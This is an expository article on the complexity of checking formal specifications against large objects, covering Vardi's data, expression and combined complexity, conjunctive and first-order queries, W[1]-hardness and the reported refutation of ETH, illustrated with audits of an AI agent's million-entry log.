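# Checking a short specification against a large object: data complexity, combined complexity and query size

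## What it means to check a specification against an object

Model checking means deciding whether an object satisfies a specification. The object can be a database, a graph, a program's output or the log of a run. The specification is a statement about that object in a formal language. Database theorists call such a statement a query, and logicians call it a sentence or a formula. The object is often much larger than the specification. A bank may run one line of SQL, the standard database language, on a table with a billion rows. The operator of an AI agent (a language model that takes actions on a computer by itself) may check a log of a million entries against a rule of a dozen words. The computing resources a check needs can depend on the size of either input and on how the two interact.

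### The argument from short rules

Many people assume that judging work takes less effort than producing it, especially when the standard is short. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave this as one of five reasons to expect that humans could supervise AI systems doing safety research. Leike's examples include chess, smartphones and peer review. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike also lists formal examples, including model checking. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but trivial to check.

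Both writers concede that checking is not always easier than producing. Leike notes that encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. In Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

The formal part of Leike's case rests on NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. A good objection in the short essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is that NP therefore supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation wherever verification is easy. The essay's counterexample is the property "this program halts". Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

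That property is three words long, so the length of a rule alone puts no limit on how long it takes to check. The example is extreme because a program may run forever. A log is finite, and for the specifications defined below, a machine can always finish the check by trying every combination of entries. The remaining question is how long that takes. The argument from short rules holds only if some procedure can apply every rule of a given short length in not much more time than it takes to read the object once. Whether such a procedure exists depends on what a rule may contain and what the object looks like.

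### The object: a log of one million entries

Suppose an AI agent has worked for several weeks and left a log of n = 1,000,000 entries. Each entry describes one event, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The logging software has also stored m = 1,000,000 links of the form "entry x used data from entry y". There are n² = 10¹² ordered pairs of entries, so only one pair in a million has a link.

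A relation is a set of rows, or tuples, that all have the same number of places. The links form a two-place relation, Used, where Used(x, y) holds when the log has a link from x to y. Relations with one place serve as labels. Email(x) holds when entry x records sending an email, Secret(x) when it records reading a confidential file, and Approval(x) when it contains a human's permission. A database, which logicians call a finite structure, is a finite set of entries together with a finite number of relations on them. The log, with Used and the three labels, is a database. It is also a directed graph, with entries as points and links as arrows.

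The textbook chapters *Expressiveness and Complexity* give a much smaller example, a relation G with the four pairs (a, b), (b, a), (a, c) and (b, c). The query returns every x for which G(x, y) holds for some y. The answer is a and b, since c is never first in a pair. If G were the link relation of a log with three entries, this query would return the entries that used data from another entry.

The same chapters restrict queries to information in the relations. Asking for "the first vertex" in the computer's memory does not count as a query, because a different storage layout would change the answer. So a specification can mention the order of events in the log only if some relation, such as Before(x, y), contains that order.

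### The specification: two formal languages

A conjunctive query states that some entries exist which together satisfy every relation on a list. Mengel (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation*, writes it simply as a list of relations with variables in their places. Such queries can return a table of answers, but a check needs only yes or no, and a query of that kind is called Boolean. An example over the log is "some email used data from a confidential file":

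∃x ∃y ( Email(x) ∧ Used(x, y) ∧ Secret(y) )

The sign ∃ stands for "there is" and ∧ for "and". If entry 812,004 records sending an email and using data from entry 97, and entry 97 records reading a confidential file, then the two entries together make the statement true and are a witness for it.

First-order sentences add "or", "not" and "for every" (∀), in any combination. "Every email used data from some approval" becomes

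∀x ( Email(x) → ∃y ( Used(x, y) ∧ Approval(y) ) )

where the arrow means "if … then" and abbreviates a combination of "not" and "or". No pair of entries can serve as a witness here, since the sentence makes a claim about all the emails at once.

First-order logic is the core of SQL (Siebertz and Vigny, 2024, *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems*). Its variables stand for single entries, never for sets of entries. It cannot express whether a graph is connected, or general statements about quantity, such as "more than half of the entries are emails". Nor can any first-order sentence over Used express a related property that matters more for audits, "this email depends on that file through a chain of links of any length". A sentence can express a chain of exactly three links, because it can name the two entries in between.

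The simplest way to check a first-order sentence is with nested loops, one for each variable. For the two-variable sentence about approvals, the outer loop runs through all x and the inner loop through all y, which makes n × n, or a trillion, combinations. A faster program reads the list of links once, marks every x whose y is an approval, and then looks for an email without a mark, which takes around two million steps. Both programs give the same answer for the same short specification and log, so the number of steps needed to check a rule depends on the best available algorithm and can't be determined from the rule's text alone. For some specifications, nobody knows an algorithm much faster than the nested loops.

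### How cost grows with size

Computer scientists describe running time by its growth and ignore constant factors. An algorithm takes O(n²) time if, for large n, its number of steps stays below some constant times n². The notation o(n) sets a stricter upper limit, describing a quantity that grows more slowly than n, so that its ratio to n shrinks towards zero.

For an object of this size, the exponent matters far more than the constants, though constants also matter in practice. Take a machine that does a billion elementary steps per second, where a step is something like following one link or comparing two numbers. A procedure with n steps finishes the log in a millisecond. Two nested loops over the log take n² steps, or about 17 minutes, and a third makes it n³ steps, or about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 32 years to 12 days, but a fourth loop would multiply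 the time by n, which more than cancels the gain.

Polynomial time, or P, is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input size. Theorists treat these as the feasible problems. This standard is generous, since an algorithm that takes n³ steps on an input of size n meets it but can be too slow when n is large.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. For a conjunctive query, the witness is such a certificate. Given ten entries and 45 required links between them, a program can check the witness with 45 lookups. Without the witness, the program has to search for one. Trying every possible certificate always works but can take exponential time, and most researchers assume, without proof, that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time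 algorithm. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and it contains NP. The nested loops show that a computation can use little memory and still take many steps. Each loop only has to store the position of its current entry, and 20 bits are enough to number a million entries. Ten loops therefore need 200 bits of working memory, but they take n¹⁰ steps.

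Mengel notes that when both the query (the specification) and the database (the object) count as input, answering conjunctive queries is NP-hard and answering first-order queries is PSPACE-hard. Mengel calls this view "very pessimistic" because it lets the query grow with the database, while real queries tend to stay short. The next section covers Moshe Vardi's three measures of the complexity of answering queries, which separate the size of the query from the size of the database.

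### When the length of the rule stays out of the exponent

Parameterized complexity measures the specification separately from the object. Let n be the size of the object and k the size of the specification, or the number of its variables. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where f is any computable function and the constant c does not depend on k. A larger specification may slow the check by a large factor, but it never raises the power of n. In Mengel's shorthand, 2ᵏn is good and nᵏ is bad.

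Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the contrast with two graph problems, and both translate easily to the log. Suppose an auditor wants to pick k entries so that every link has at least one end among them, a problem known as vertex cover. An algorithm takes any link that the chosen entries do not yet touch and tries adding each of its two ends, since one of them has to be in the selection. It repeats this up to k times, so there are at most 2ᵏ ways to choose, each requiring roughly one pass over the log. For k = 10 that is about a thousand passes, which take a second or two.

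Suppose the auditor wants to find k entries with a link, in either direction, between every two of them. This is the k-clique problem. The obvious method checks every group of k entries, which takes on the order of nᵏ steps for n entries, or 10⁶⁰ when n is a million and k is 10.

| k | 2ᵏ · n steps | nᵏ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2 | 4 milliseconds | 17 minutes |
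| 3 | 8 milliseconds | 32 years |
| 10 | 1 second | 3 × 10⁴³ years |
| 20 | 17 minutes | 3 × 10¹⁰³ years |
| 30 | 12 days | 3 × 10¹⁶³ years |

The middle column also shows that "tractable" restricts how the running time grows with n, but not how it grows with k. With 2ᵏ, checking the log becomes inconveniently slow somewhere between k = 20 and k = 30. The definition also allows functions that grow much faster. If f(k) is 2 to the power 2ᵏ, checking a specification of size 5 takes 50 days, and checking one of size 6 takes almost 600 million years.

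### Evidence that a faster method does not exist

A slow algorithm is weak evidence that a problem is hard, since someone may find a faster one. To argue that no faster one exists, theorists compare the problem with others that researchers have tried and failed to solve quickly. Theorists also have names for the levels of difficulty.

W[1] is the class of problems that an algorithm can translate into k-clique with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as k-clique, and researchers believe that no such problem is fixed-parameter tractable. AW[*] is much higher in the same hierarchy. Siebertz and Vigny state that model checking for first-order sentences, with sentence size as the parameter, is complete for AW[*], which means that the class is exactly as hard as that task. They also report the conjecture that each class in the hierarchy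 is strictly harder than the one below it.

Two further assumptions, both about satisfiability, are common in the older literature. The input to 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses joined by "and", each with up to three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its v variables makes the formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜᵛ steps for some constant c above zero. The strong version (SETH) is that, as longer clauses are allowed, the number of steps needed comes arbitrarily close to that of trying all 2ᵛ assignments.

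Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI model, that solves satisfiability for any fixed clause length in 2 to the power O(v log log v / √log v) steps, an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than v. It came with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation the same month. In late November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof.

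The refutation of ETH does not change the running time for anyone with a log to check. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. The refutation does damage the theory, because hundreds of published lower bounds assume ETH. One of them, cited by Siebertz and Vigny, is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent for first-order model checking to o(k), where k is the length of the sentence. The failure of the hypotheses removes that support for their consequences but does not make them false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

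Researchers have begun to replace ETH with other assumptions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the old bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, from a weaker 1990 conjecture about satisfiability that the new algorithms do not affect. For checking specifications, the more important remaining assumption is that k-clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, written FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption does not imply ETH, so it stands as a separate conjecture. Molter's paper uses it as the new starting point.

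FPT ≠ W[1] gives a weaker bound than ETH did. It implies that the exponent of n must depend on k, but does not determine how quickly the exponent must grow. It would still allow an algorithm for k-clique that takes n to the power √k steps. On the log, with k = 10, such an algorithm would need about 300 years, while the plain search needs 3 × 10⁴³ years. To rule out such algorithms, Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis about cliques in a k-by-k grid of points. Molter describes how this hypothesis restores the old bound, that no algorithm for k-clique has an exponent of n that grows more slowly than k.

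## Deciding which size to measure: data, expression and combined complexity

Complexity theory usually measures the resources needed to solve a problem against a single number, the length of the whole input. For someone checking a log against a rule, that number is the size of the log plus the size of the rule, and the sum doesn't show how much each contributes. In *Database Queries*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gives 10⁹ + 100 as a typical input size, a billion for the data and a hundred for the query. He then asks which of two larger inputs would be more challenging, 2 · 10⁹ + 100 or 10⁹ + 200.

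Doubling the data makes the input almost twice as long, and doubling the query hardly changes its length, but doubling the query can increase the running time far more. For example, two nested loops check a rule with two variables on the million-entry log in 17 minutes. Doubling the number of log entries increases this to 67 minutes, while doubling the number of variables requires four nested loops and n⁴ = 10²⁴ steps, which would take about 32 million years.

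### Three measures

The remedy is to hold one input still while the other grows. Vardi (1982), in *The Complexity of Relational Query Languages*, distinguished three measures:

- Data complexity is the cost as a function of the object's size, for one fixed specification. Only the object counts as input.
- Expression complexity is the cost as a function of the specification's size, for one fixed object. Only the specification counts as input.
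- Combined complexity is the cost as a function of both sizes, when both the specification and the object are input.

Vardi's lecture gives a practical example for each of the two one-sided measures, expression complexity and data complexity. Census data stay the same for ten years while analysts run many different queries on them, so expression complexity matters. A trader looking for price differences repeatedly runs the same query on constantly changing prices, so data complexity matters. Agent logs can fit either case. A company that applies one written policy to every new log should look at data complexity, while expression complexity is the relevant measure for an investigator who has a single log from an incident and a growing list of questions.

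All three measures describe a whole language, such as first-order logic. *Database Theory* (Lanzinger, 2024) defines a language as belonging to a complexity class "in data complexity" if the checking problem for every query in the language belongs to that class. The language is hard for the class if the checking problem for at least one query is hard for it. So if first-order logic has polynomial data complexity, each query has a polynomial bound, but not necessarily the same one.

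The distinction also reconciled two results that Ashok Chandra and David Harel had published in 1979. One was that evaluating first-order queries is PSPACE-complete, and the other was that evaluating fixpoint queries takes only polynomial time. These seemed to conflict, because fixpoint queries are first-order queries with recursion added and so cannot be easier to evaluate. However, the PSPACE result applies when the query can grow, while the polynomial-time result applies when the query is fixed.

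Vardi preferred the name "expression complexity" to "query complexity" because this measure depends on notation. The expressions R × R × R × R × R × R × R × R × R × R and R¹⁰ stand for the same query, but the first is several times longer. Similarly, a rule that is short in English can be long as a formal specification. "Some email depends on a confidential file through a chain of exactly 1,000 links" becomes a conjunctive query that lists a thousand Used relations. Applying the results below therefore requires counting the symbols or variables of the formal version.

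### One loop for each variable

The obvious way to check a first-order sentence is the one from the approvals example, with a loop for every variable. University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025), a set of lecture slides, writes out the program for a sentence of the following form, translated here to the log:

∃x ( Approval(x) ∧ ∀y ( Email(y) → Before(x, y) ) )

The sentence means that some approval came before every email. The program starts with the answer "false" and goes through all entries x. Whenever x is an approval, the program sets a flag to "true" and runs an inner loop through all entries y. If y is an email that did not come after x, it sets the flag to "false". If the flag is still "true" at the end of the inner loop, the answer becomes "true". In general, a loop for "there is" starts at "false" and looks for a success, and a loop for "for every" starts at "true" and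 looks for a failure.

Any first-order sentence can take a form in which all the quantifiers stand at the front, and then the program is a nest of k loops for k variables, with a few lookups in the innermost one. Each loop runs through n entries, so the lookups happen nᵏ times. An older set of slides, University of Washington's *Query Complexity* (2013), does this for a query with four variables. Over the log, a sentence of the same shape would be "some entry used an entry y such that everything y used had itself used something":

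∃x ∃y ( Used(x, y) ∧ ∀z ( Used(y, z) → ∃u Used(z, u) ) )

The program in the slides takes at most n⁴ steps. It often takes fewer, because it enters the loop for z only if x and y have a link, and the loop for u only if y and z have one. If each entry in the log used exactly one other, the program would check 10¹² pairs (x, y) and find a million links. It would then try a million values of z for each link, find a million chains, and try up to a million values of u for each chain. This takes about 3 · 10¹² steps, or 50 minutes, instead of the 32 million years needed for n⁴ steps. The program saves this time because links are scarce. Before(x, y) holds for half of all pairs, so a rule about the order of events would let the program skip much less.

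These programs need very little memory by comparison. *Database Theory* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that works on sentences of any form. To check "A or B", it checks A and then B. To check "there is an x such that A", it tries each entry as the value of x, calls itself on A, and reuses the same memory for the next entry. It never has more calls open at once than the sentence has symbols, and each open call stores only the current values of the variables. If the sentence has s symbols, the memory is at most a constant times s² · log n. For 50 symbols and the million-entry log, where log n is 20 bits, this product is 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes.

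This bound gives two of the standard results. If the sentence can grow, s² · log n is still polynomial in the total input size, so checking first-order sentences is in PSPACE. If the sentence is fixed, s is a constant, and the memory grows only with the logarithm of the object's size. Problems solvable in that much memory form the class LOGSPACE, which lies inside P.

The running time changes in the same way. The loops take n³ steps for a sentence with three variables and n¹² for one with twelve. Both are fixed powers of n, so both sentences can be checked "in polynomial time", as can every other first-order sentence. This follows from treating k as a constant and doesn't require a clever algorithm.

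First-order logic is in AC⁰, a class even lower than LOGSPACE. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve, where a circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates and each gate may take any number of inputs. Replacing each "there is" with an "or" over all entries and each "for every" with an "and" over all entries turns a first-order sentence into such a circuit. The number of layers depends only on the sentence. The Washington slides show this for the question of whether a graph contains a triangle, which is three points all linked to one another. Four points allow four possible triangles, so the circuit has four "and" gates that feed one "or" gate.

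All gates in one layer can work at the same time, which is why Arenas and colleagues repeat the description of first-order evaluation as "embarrassingly parallel". But the circuit has an "and" gate for each possible triangle, and a million points give about 1.7 · 10¹⁷ of them. A single machine that evaluates a billion gates per second would need more than five years to evaluate these gates. The depth of the circuit measures how long the check takes with unlimited hardware, while the total work is still close to n³.

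### Hard queries on tiny databases

The nested loops give only upper limits. Two translations of known hard problems provide the evidence that long specifications are hard to check, and the objects in them are too small to cause the difficulty.

A graph is 3-colourable if someone can give each point one of three colours so that linked points always have different colours. Deciding this is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and is also NP-hard. Now take a database with a single relation, Differ, which has six rows: (red, green), (green, red), (red, blue), (blue, red), (green, blue) and (blue, green). The graph itself becomes the query. Each point turns into a variable, and each link turns into a requirement that two variables differ. For four points that are all linked to one another, the query is

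∃w ∃x ∃y ∃z ( Differ(w, x) ∧ Differ(w, y) ∧ Differ(w, z) ∧ Differ(x, y) ∧ Differ(x, z) ∧ Differ(y, z) )

The query is false because the four points would need four colours. If we drop the last requirement, Differ(y, z), it becomes true because y and z can share a colour. In general, the query is true on the six-row database exactly when the graph is 3-colourable, and a witness for the query is a valid colouring.

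The query can be written down in one pass over the graph, so a polynomial-time procedure for checking conjunctive queries on these six rows would also solve 3-colouring in polynomial time, and with it every problem in NP. A graph with 100 points gives a query with 100 variables, and trying all 3¹⁰⁰ combinations would take about 10³¹ years. Faster algorithms are known, but none runs in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues, who use the same six rows as an example, also give the version with two colours and a two-row table. This version is easy because the colour of one point forces the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, until the procedure has either coloured the whole connected part or found a contradiction. Some fixed objects are therefore too simple to make the queries hard, but a table with six rows can be enough.

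Vardi credits the NP-completeness of conjunctive queries on a fixed database to Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin's 1977 paper *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Databases*. It has many proofs. The one in the 2025 Washington slides reduces from 3-SAT and uses four tables of seven rows each. A three-literal clause rules out only one of the eight combinations of true and false, and each table lists the seven that remain for one type of clause.

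First-order sentences can encode something harder. A quantified Boolean formula has "there is" or "for every" in front of each of its true-or-false variables, in any order, and deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Arenas and colleagues translate it to a database with two entries, 0 and 1, and two rows, Zero(0) and One(1). Each variable x in the formula becomes One(x), and each ¬x becomes ¬One(x). The formula (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z), for example, turns into

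( One(x) ∧ One(y) ) ∨ ( ¬One(x) ∧ One(z) )

With ∃x ∀y ∃z in front, the sentence is true, because x = 0 and z = 1 work for either value of y. With ∃x ∀y ∀z in front, it is false, because x = 1 fails when y = 0, and x = 0 fails when z = 0. So changing a single quantifier can reverse the answer. A "yes" also has no obvious short certificate, because the right value for a later variable may depend on all the "for every" variables before it, and a table with the right choice for each case can be exponentially long.

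For a sentence with 60 variables, nested loops over these two entries must try 2⁶⁰ combinations, which takes about 37 years at a billion combinations per second. Arenas and colleagues write that "the entire difficulty of the problem is encoded in the query".

### The gap between the measures

A third kind of specification belongs in the comparison, since it covers the audit question that first-order logic cannot express, whether an email depends on a confidential file through a chain of links of any length. Datalog is a query language made of rules that may refer to their own results, and fixpoint logic adds the same ability to first-order logic. Two rules define the chains:

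Path(x, y) holds if Used(x, y) holds.
Path(x, y) holds if, for some z, both Path(x, z) and Used(z, y) hold.

A program can apply the rules repeatedly until a round adds no new row. Path has two columns, so it has at most n² rows, and each round except the last adds at least one. For these two rules, the program therefore finishes in polynomial time. A table with k columns, however, can have up to nᵏ rows, so even on a two-entry database, a table with 60 columns can grow to 2⁶⁰ rows. The relevant class is then EXPTIME, which contains the problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size.

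| Language | Example over the log | Data complexity | Combined complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries | Some email used data from a confidential file | AC⁰ | NP-complete |
| First-order logic | Every email used data from some approval | AC⁰ | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixpoint logic, Datalog | Some email depends on a confidential file through a chain of any length | P | EXPTIME-complete |

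The table has no column for expression complexity because, for all three languages, it falls in the same class as combined complexity. The two reductions show why for conjunctive queries and first-order logic, since the problem is already as hard as in the combined case when the object is fixed and has only a handful of rows. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1997), in *On the Complexity of Database Queries*, remark that theorists rarely distinguish the two measures.

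Vardi observed that expression complexity is usually one exponential above data complexity. For first-order logic, the memory needed goes from logarithmic to polynomial, and for fixpoint logic, the time goes from polynomial to exponential. Vardi's lecture lists two stronger languages with the same pattern, one going from NP to NEXPTIME (its exponential-time counterpart) and the other from polynomial to exponential memory. The expression nᵏ shows where the exponential comes from, since it is polynomial in n when k is fixed at 3 but becomes 2ᵏ when n is fixed at 2.

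Conjunctive queries are an exception to this pattern. They have the same data complexity that the table lists for first-order logic, but their combined complexity is only NP-complete. The gap also shrinks or disappears if a language limits the number of variables in its queries. A later section uses this limit to make specifications easier to check.

### A small query on a huge database

The results in the table seem either very good or very bad, depending on the measure. Most database theorists considered data complexity more relevant, since queries are much shorter than databases. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis argued that neither measure suits the normal case of a small query on a huge database.

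They object that combined complexity treats the query and the database alike. In the reductions above, the hard cases have a query with dozens or hundreds of variables and a database with two or six rows, and hardly anyone's data look like that. An auditor with a twelve-word rule therefore learns very little from the fact that such a check is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard.

Data complexity has the opposite fault. "Polynomial" here means a running time of n^q, where q is the size of the query, and that is what the known algorithms took. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis accept that q is far smaller than n, but they deny that this makes it reasonable to treat q as a constant. When n is huge, n^q is impractical even for small q. They also question the rule of thumb that polynomial algorithms for practical problems tend to have small exponents. That may be true of sorting or finding shortest paths, where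 the problem fixes the exponent, but here the exponent depends on the size of the query.

The goal was fixed-parameter tractability with the query size as the parameter, preferably with a very small exponent of n. Program verification offered a precedent. One common language for specifying a program's behaviour over time has a PSPACE-complete model-checking problem, but an algorithm can solve it in time exponential in the specification and only linear in the program. This works well because specifications are short and programs are long. Arenas and colleagues make the same point by comparing running times. For a query of size q = 10 on the log, an algorithm with 2ᑫ · n steps takes one second, while one with q · n² steps takes almost three hours, even though the second formula contains no exponential.

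No such algorithm exists for recursive queries. Vardi proved in 1982, without relying on any unproved assumption, that there are fixpoint queries of size polynomial in k that a machine can evaluate in nᵏ steps but not in nᵏ⁻¹. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis note that the proof also works for Datalog, with rules that build tables whose number of columns grows with k. Some recursive rules are still fast. To find out whether any email depends on a confidential file, a program can start at the confidential files and follow the links outwards, visiting each link once. That takes a few milliseconds on the log.

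A proof that the exponent of n must also depend on the sentence in first-order logic would show that P and PSPACE are different, which is a major open question. If they were equal, some algorithm could check every first-order sentence in time polynomial in both sizes, and the exponent would not depend on the sentence. For conjunctive queries, a similar proof would show that P and NP are different. This obstacle doesn't arise for fixpoint logic, because P and EXPTIME are already known to be different. For first-order logic and conjunctive queries, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis could show only that a constant exponent is unlikely, by comparison with problems such as k-clique. The next two sections explain how.

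Arenas and colleagues ask how databases can answer enormous numbers of queries every day when their most basic problem is PSPACE-complete. They answer that real databases are orders of magnitude larger than the queries. This is a good reply to the hardness results for combined complexity, but it doesn't answer Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's objection to data complexity, which already assumes that the query is small.

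Vardi's lecture suggests a different explanation for the success of databases. A database usually evaluates a query by combining tables one after another, and large intermediate results account for most of the computation. Combining five tables can give an empty result even when the first three together give an enormous one. Vardi compares this to working out 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, up to a final factor of 0. Someone who notices the 0 first can skip the multiplication. Database software searches for an order of evaluation that keeps the intermediate tables small, and such an order exists for many everyday queries. Whether it exists depends on how the relations in the query are connected and on the data, neither of which can be determined from the query's length. Vardi concludes that the characteristics of queries matter much more than the size of the data.

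### What one more variable costs

Evaluating a query can be impractically slow even where the table above lists polynomial data complexity. Neil Immerman's *Relational Queries Computable in Polynomial Time* (1982), published the same year that Vardi introduced the term, describes queries that require polynomial time in the size of the database as "usually prohibitively expensive". In Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's formal definition, a language has polynomial data complexity if some algorithm evaluates every query Q in time O(n to the power f(Q)), where the function f assigns a whole number to each query. The definition puts no limit on f, so the exponent can vary from query to query and be arbitrarily large.

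Suppose a company's policy says that every email must come after an approval. In first-order logic this takes two variables:

∀x ( Email(x) → ∃y ( Approval(y) ∧ Before(y, x) ) )

Plain loops over the log take 17 minutes. Then a lawyer points out that people sometimes withdraw an approval, and adds the words "that nobody had revoked by then". With a label Revocation for the entries that cancel all earlier approvals, the rule becomes

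∀x ( Email(x) → ∃y ( Approval(y) ∧ Before(y, x) ∧ ¬∃z ( Revocation(z) ∧ Before(y, z) ∧ Before(z, x) ) ) )

The new clause adds a third variable and therefore a third loop, which multiplies the running time by n, from 17 minutes to 32 years. Skipping entries with the wrong label helps, but not enough. If one entry in ten is an email, one in ten an approval and one in ten a revocation, the original rule takes 10 seconds and the amended one 12 days. An exception for revocations that someone later reversed would need a fourth variable, and if one entry in ten were a reversal, the check would take about 3,000 years. All three versions of the policy are short and have a data complexity in AC⁰.

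A program can check this policy in one pass through the log by keeping a note of whether an approval is currently in force and checking the note at each email. This takes about a millisecond for both the original rule and the amended one. The existence of this shortcut can't be inferred from the AC⁰ classification, which also covers the rule "some k entries all have links to one another", for which every known algorithm still has k in the exponent of its running time.

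## Specifications that ask whether a pattern exists

A conjunctive query describes a pattern of entries and links, and checking it means searching the object for one copy of the pattern. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent summarised a file and then used both the summary and the file in an email. Without the labels, the pattern has three entries, each with a link to the other two:

∃x ∃y ∃z ( Used(x, y) ∧ Used(x, z) ∧ Used(y, z) )

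This is the query for a 3-clique, or triangle. A clique has every possible link between its entries, and the hardness results for conjunctive queries are proved by reduction from the problem of finding a clique.

### Writing a clique as a query

An entry in the log can only use data from earlier entries. If k entries all have links to one another, the latest of them used all the others, the second latest used all of those before it, and so on. The query can therefore name the entries x₁ to xₖ, from latest to earliest, and list one relation for each pair:

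∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ( Used(x₁, x₂) ∧ Used(x₁, x₃) ∧ … ∧ Used(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) )

Each listed relation, together with its variables, is an atom. The query for a k-clique has k variables and k(k−1)/2 atoms, so a 10-clique needs 10 variables and 45 atoms.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used this query to prove that checking conjunctive queries is W[1]-hard. We can translate a k-clique problem on any graph by numbering the points in any order and recording, for each edge, a link from the higher-numbered point to the lower. The result is a possible log, and the query is true on it exactly when the graph has a k-clique. Two variables can't stand for the same point, because no point has a link to itself.

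*Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (Marx, 2021) lists three conditions for such a translation. It must preserve the answer, run in f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, and keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. The 3-colouring translation in the previous section fails the third condition because it gives the query a variable for every point of the graph. The clique translation puts the graph into the database, and the query contains only the pattern. Its hard cases are therefore short queries on huge databases, the situation Papadimitriou and Yannakakis wanted a theory for. If some algorithm could check every conjunctive query with k variables in f(k) · nᶜ steps, it could also find k-cliques in that time, and FPT would equal W[1].

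Marx gives an artificial example where this kind of evidence applies but NP-hardness probably doesn't. The pattern is a clique on k variables plus a separate chain of 2ᵏ variables. For k = 10 that makes 1,034 variables, but the chain is easy to find, so nearly all the work is in finding the clique. Because the query alone is longer than 2ᵏ, k is at most the logarithm of the input size n, and plain search takes about n to the power log n steps, far fewer than the exponential number that researchers expect NP-hard problems to need. The problem is still W[1]-hard, so it is unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

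### No harder than cliques

A translation in the other direction turns any conjunctive query into a clique problem. For a query with q atoms, it builds a graph in which each point pairs an atom with a database row that could satisfy it. It links two points if their atoms are different and their rows agree on every variable the atoms share. A q-clique gives one row for each atom, with all the rows agreeing on shared variables, so such a clique exists exactly when the query is true.

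The rule "some email used data from a confidential file" has three atoms, Email(x), Used(x, y) and Secret(y). If entry 812,004 is an email that used data from the confidential entry 97, the three points pair Email(x) with row 812,004, Used(x, y) with row (812,004, 97), and Secret(y) with row 97. The rows agree on the values of x and y, so the points form a triangle. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis express the same matching of atoms to rows as a Boolean formula. Evaluating conjunctive queries is therefore in W[1], as well as W[1]-hard, with query length as the parameter.

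Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also considered the number of variables as the parameter. For each parameter, they considered both a schema fixed in advance and one given as part of the input, where the schema is the list of relations and their numbers of places. Hardness holds in all four versions, because the clique query needs only one relation with two places. Membership in W[1] is harder to prove when the parameter is the number of variables, since a query with few variables can still be long. A fixed schema limits the number of different atoms. With Used and the three labels, ten variables allow only 130 atoms. With an open schema, a program can first merge all the atoms on the same set of variables into one table, which leaves at most 1,023 atoms for ten variables, one for each non-empty set. Either way, the number of atoms is bounded by a function of the number of variables, so the translation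 to cliques still works.

The choice of parameter matters more once specifications may contain "or". A query with ten clauses of two alternatives each is equivalent to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctive queries, and a program can check them one by one. That number depends only on the length of the query, so the problem stays in W[1] when the length is the parameter. But a query with five variables can have any number of such clauses. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that the problem is hard for W[SAT], a class much higher in the hierarchy, when the number of variables is the parameter. The standard problem for W[SAT] is to decide whether a Boolean formula of any shape is true for some assignment that sets exactly k variables to true.

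### How fast the exponent has to grow

W[1]-hardness does not determine how fast the exponent of n must grow with k. For k-clique, Jianer Chen and colleagues proved that, under ETH, no algorithm runs in f(k) · n^o(k) steps for any computable f, so plain search is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. Now that ETH has been refuted, the best remaining premise for this bound is Szeider's grid hypothesis.

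The hypothesis concerns a graph whose points form k rows of k. The task is to find a clique with one point from each row, and trying every selection takes kᵏ steps, which is 2 to the power k log k. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm reduces that exponent to o(k log k). This problem can be turned into an ordinary clique problem. For example, the rows of a 20-row grid can be divided into four groups of five, each with 20⁵ = 3.2 million selections. Each selection whose points are all linked to one another becomes a point in a new graph. Two of these new points from different groups are linked if every point in one selection is linked to every point in the other. The grid has the required clique exactly when the new graph has a 4-clique. If the number of groups slowly increases with the size of the grid, an algorithm for k-clique with an exponent of o(k) would beat exhaustive search on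 the grid.

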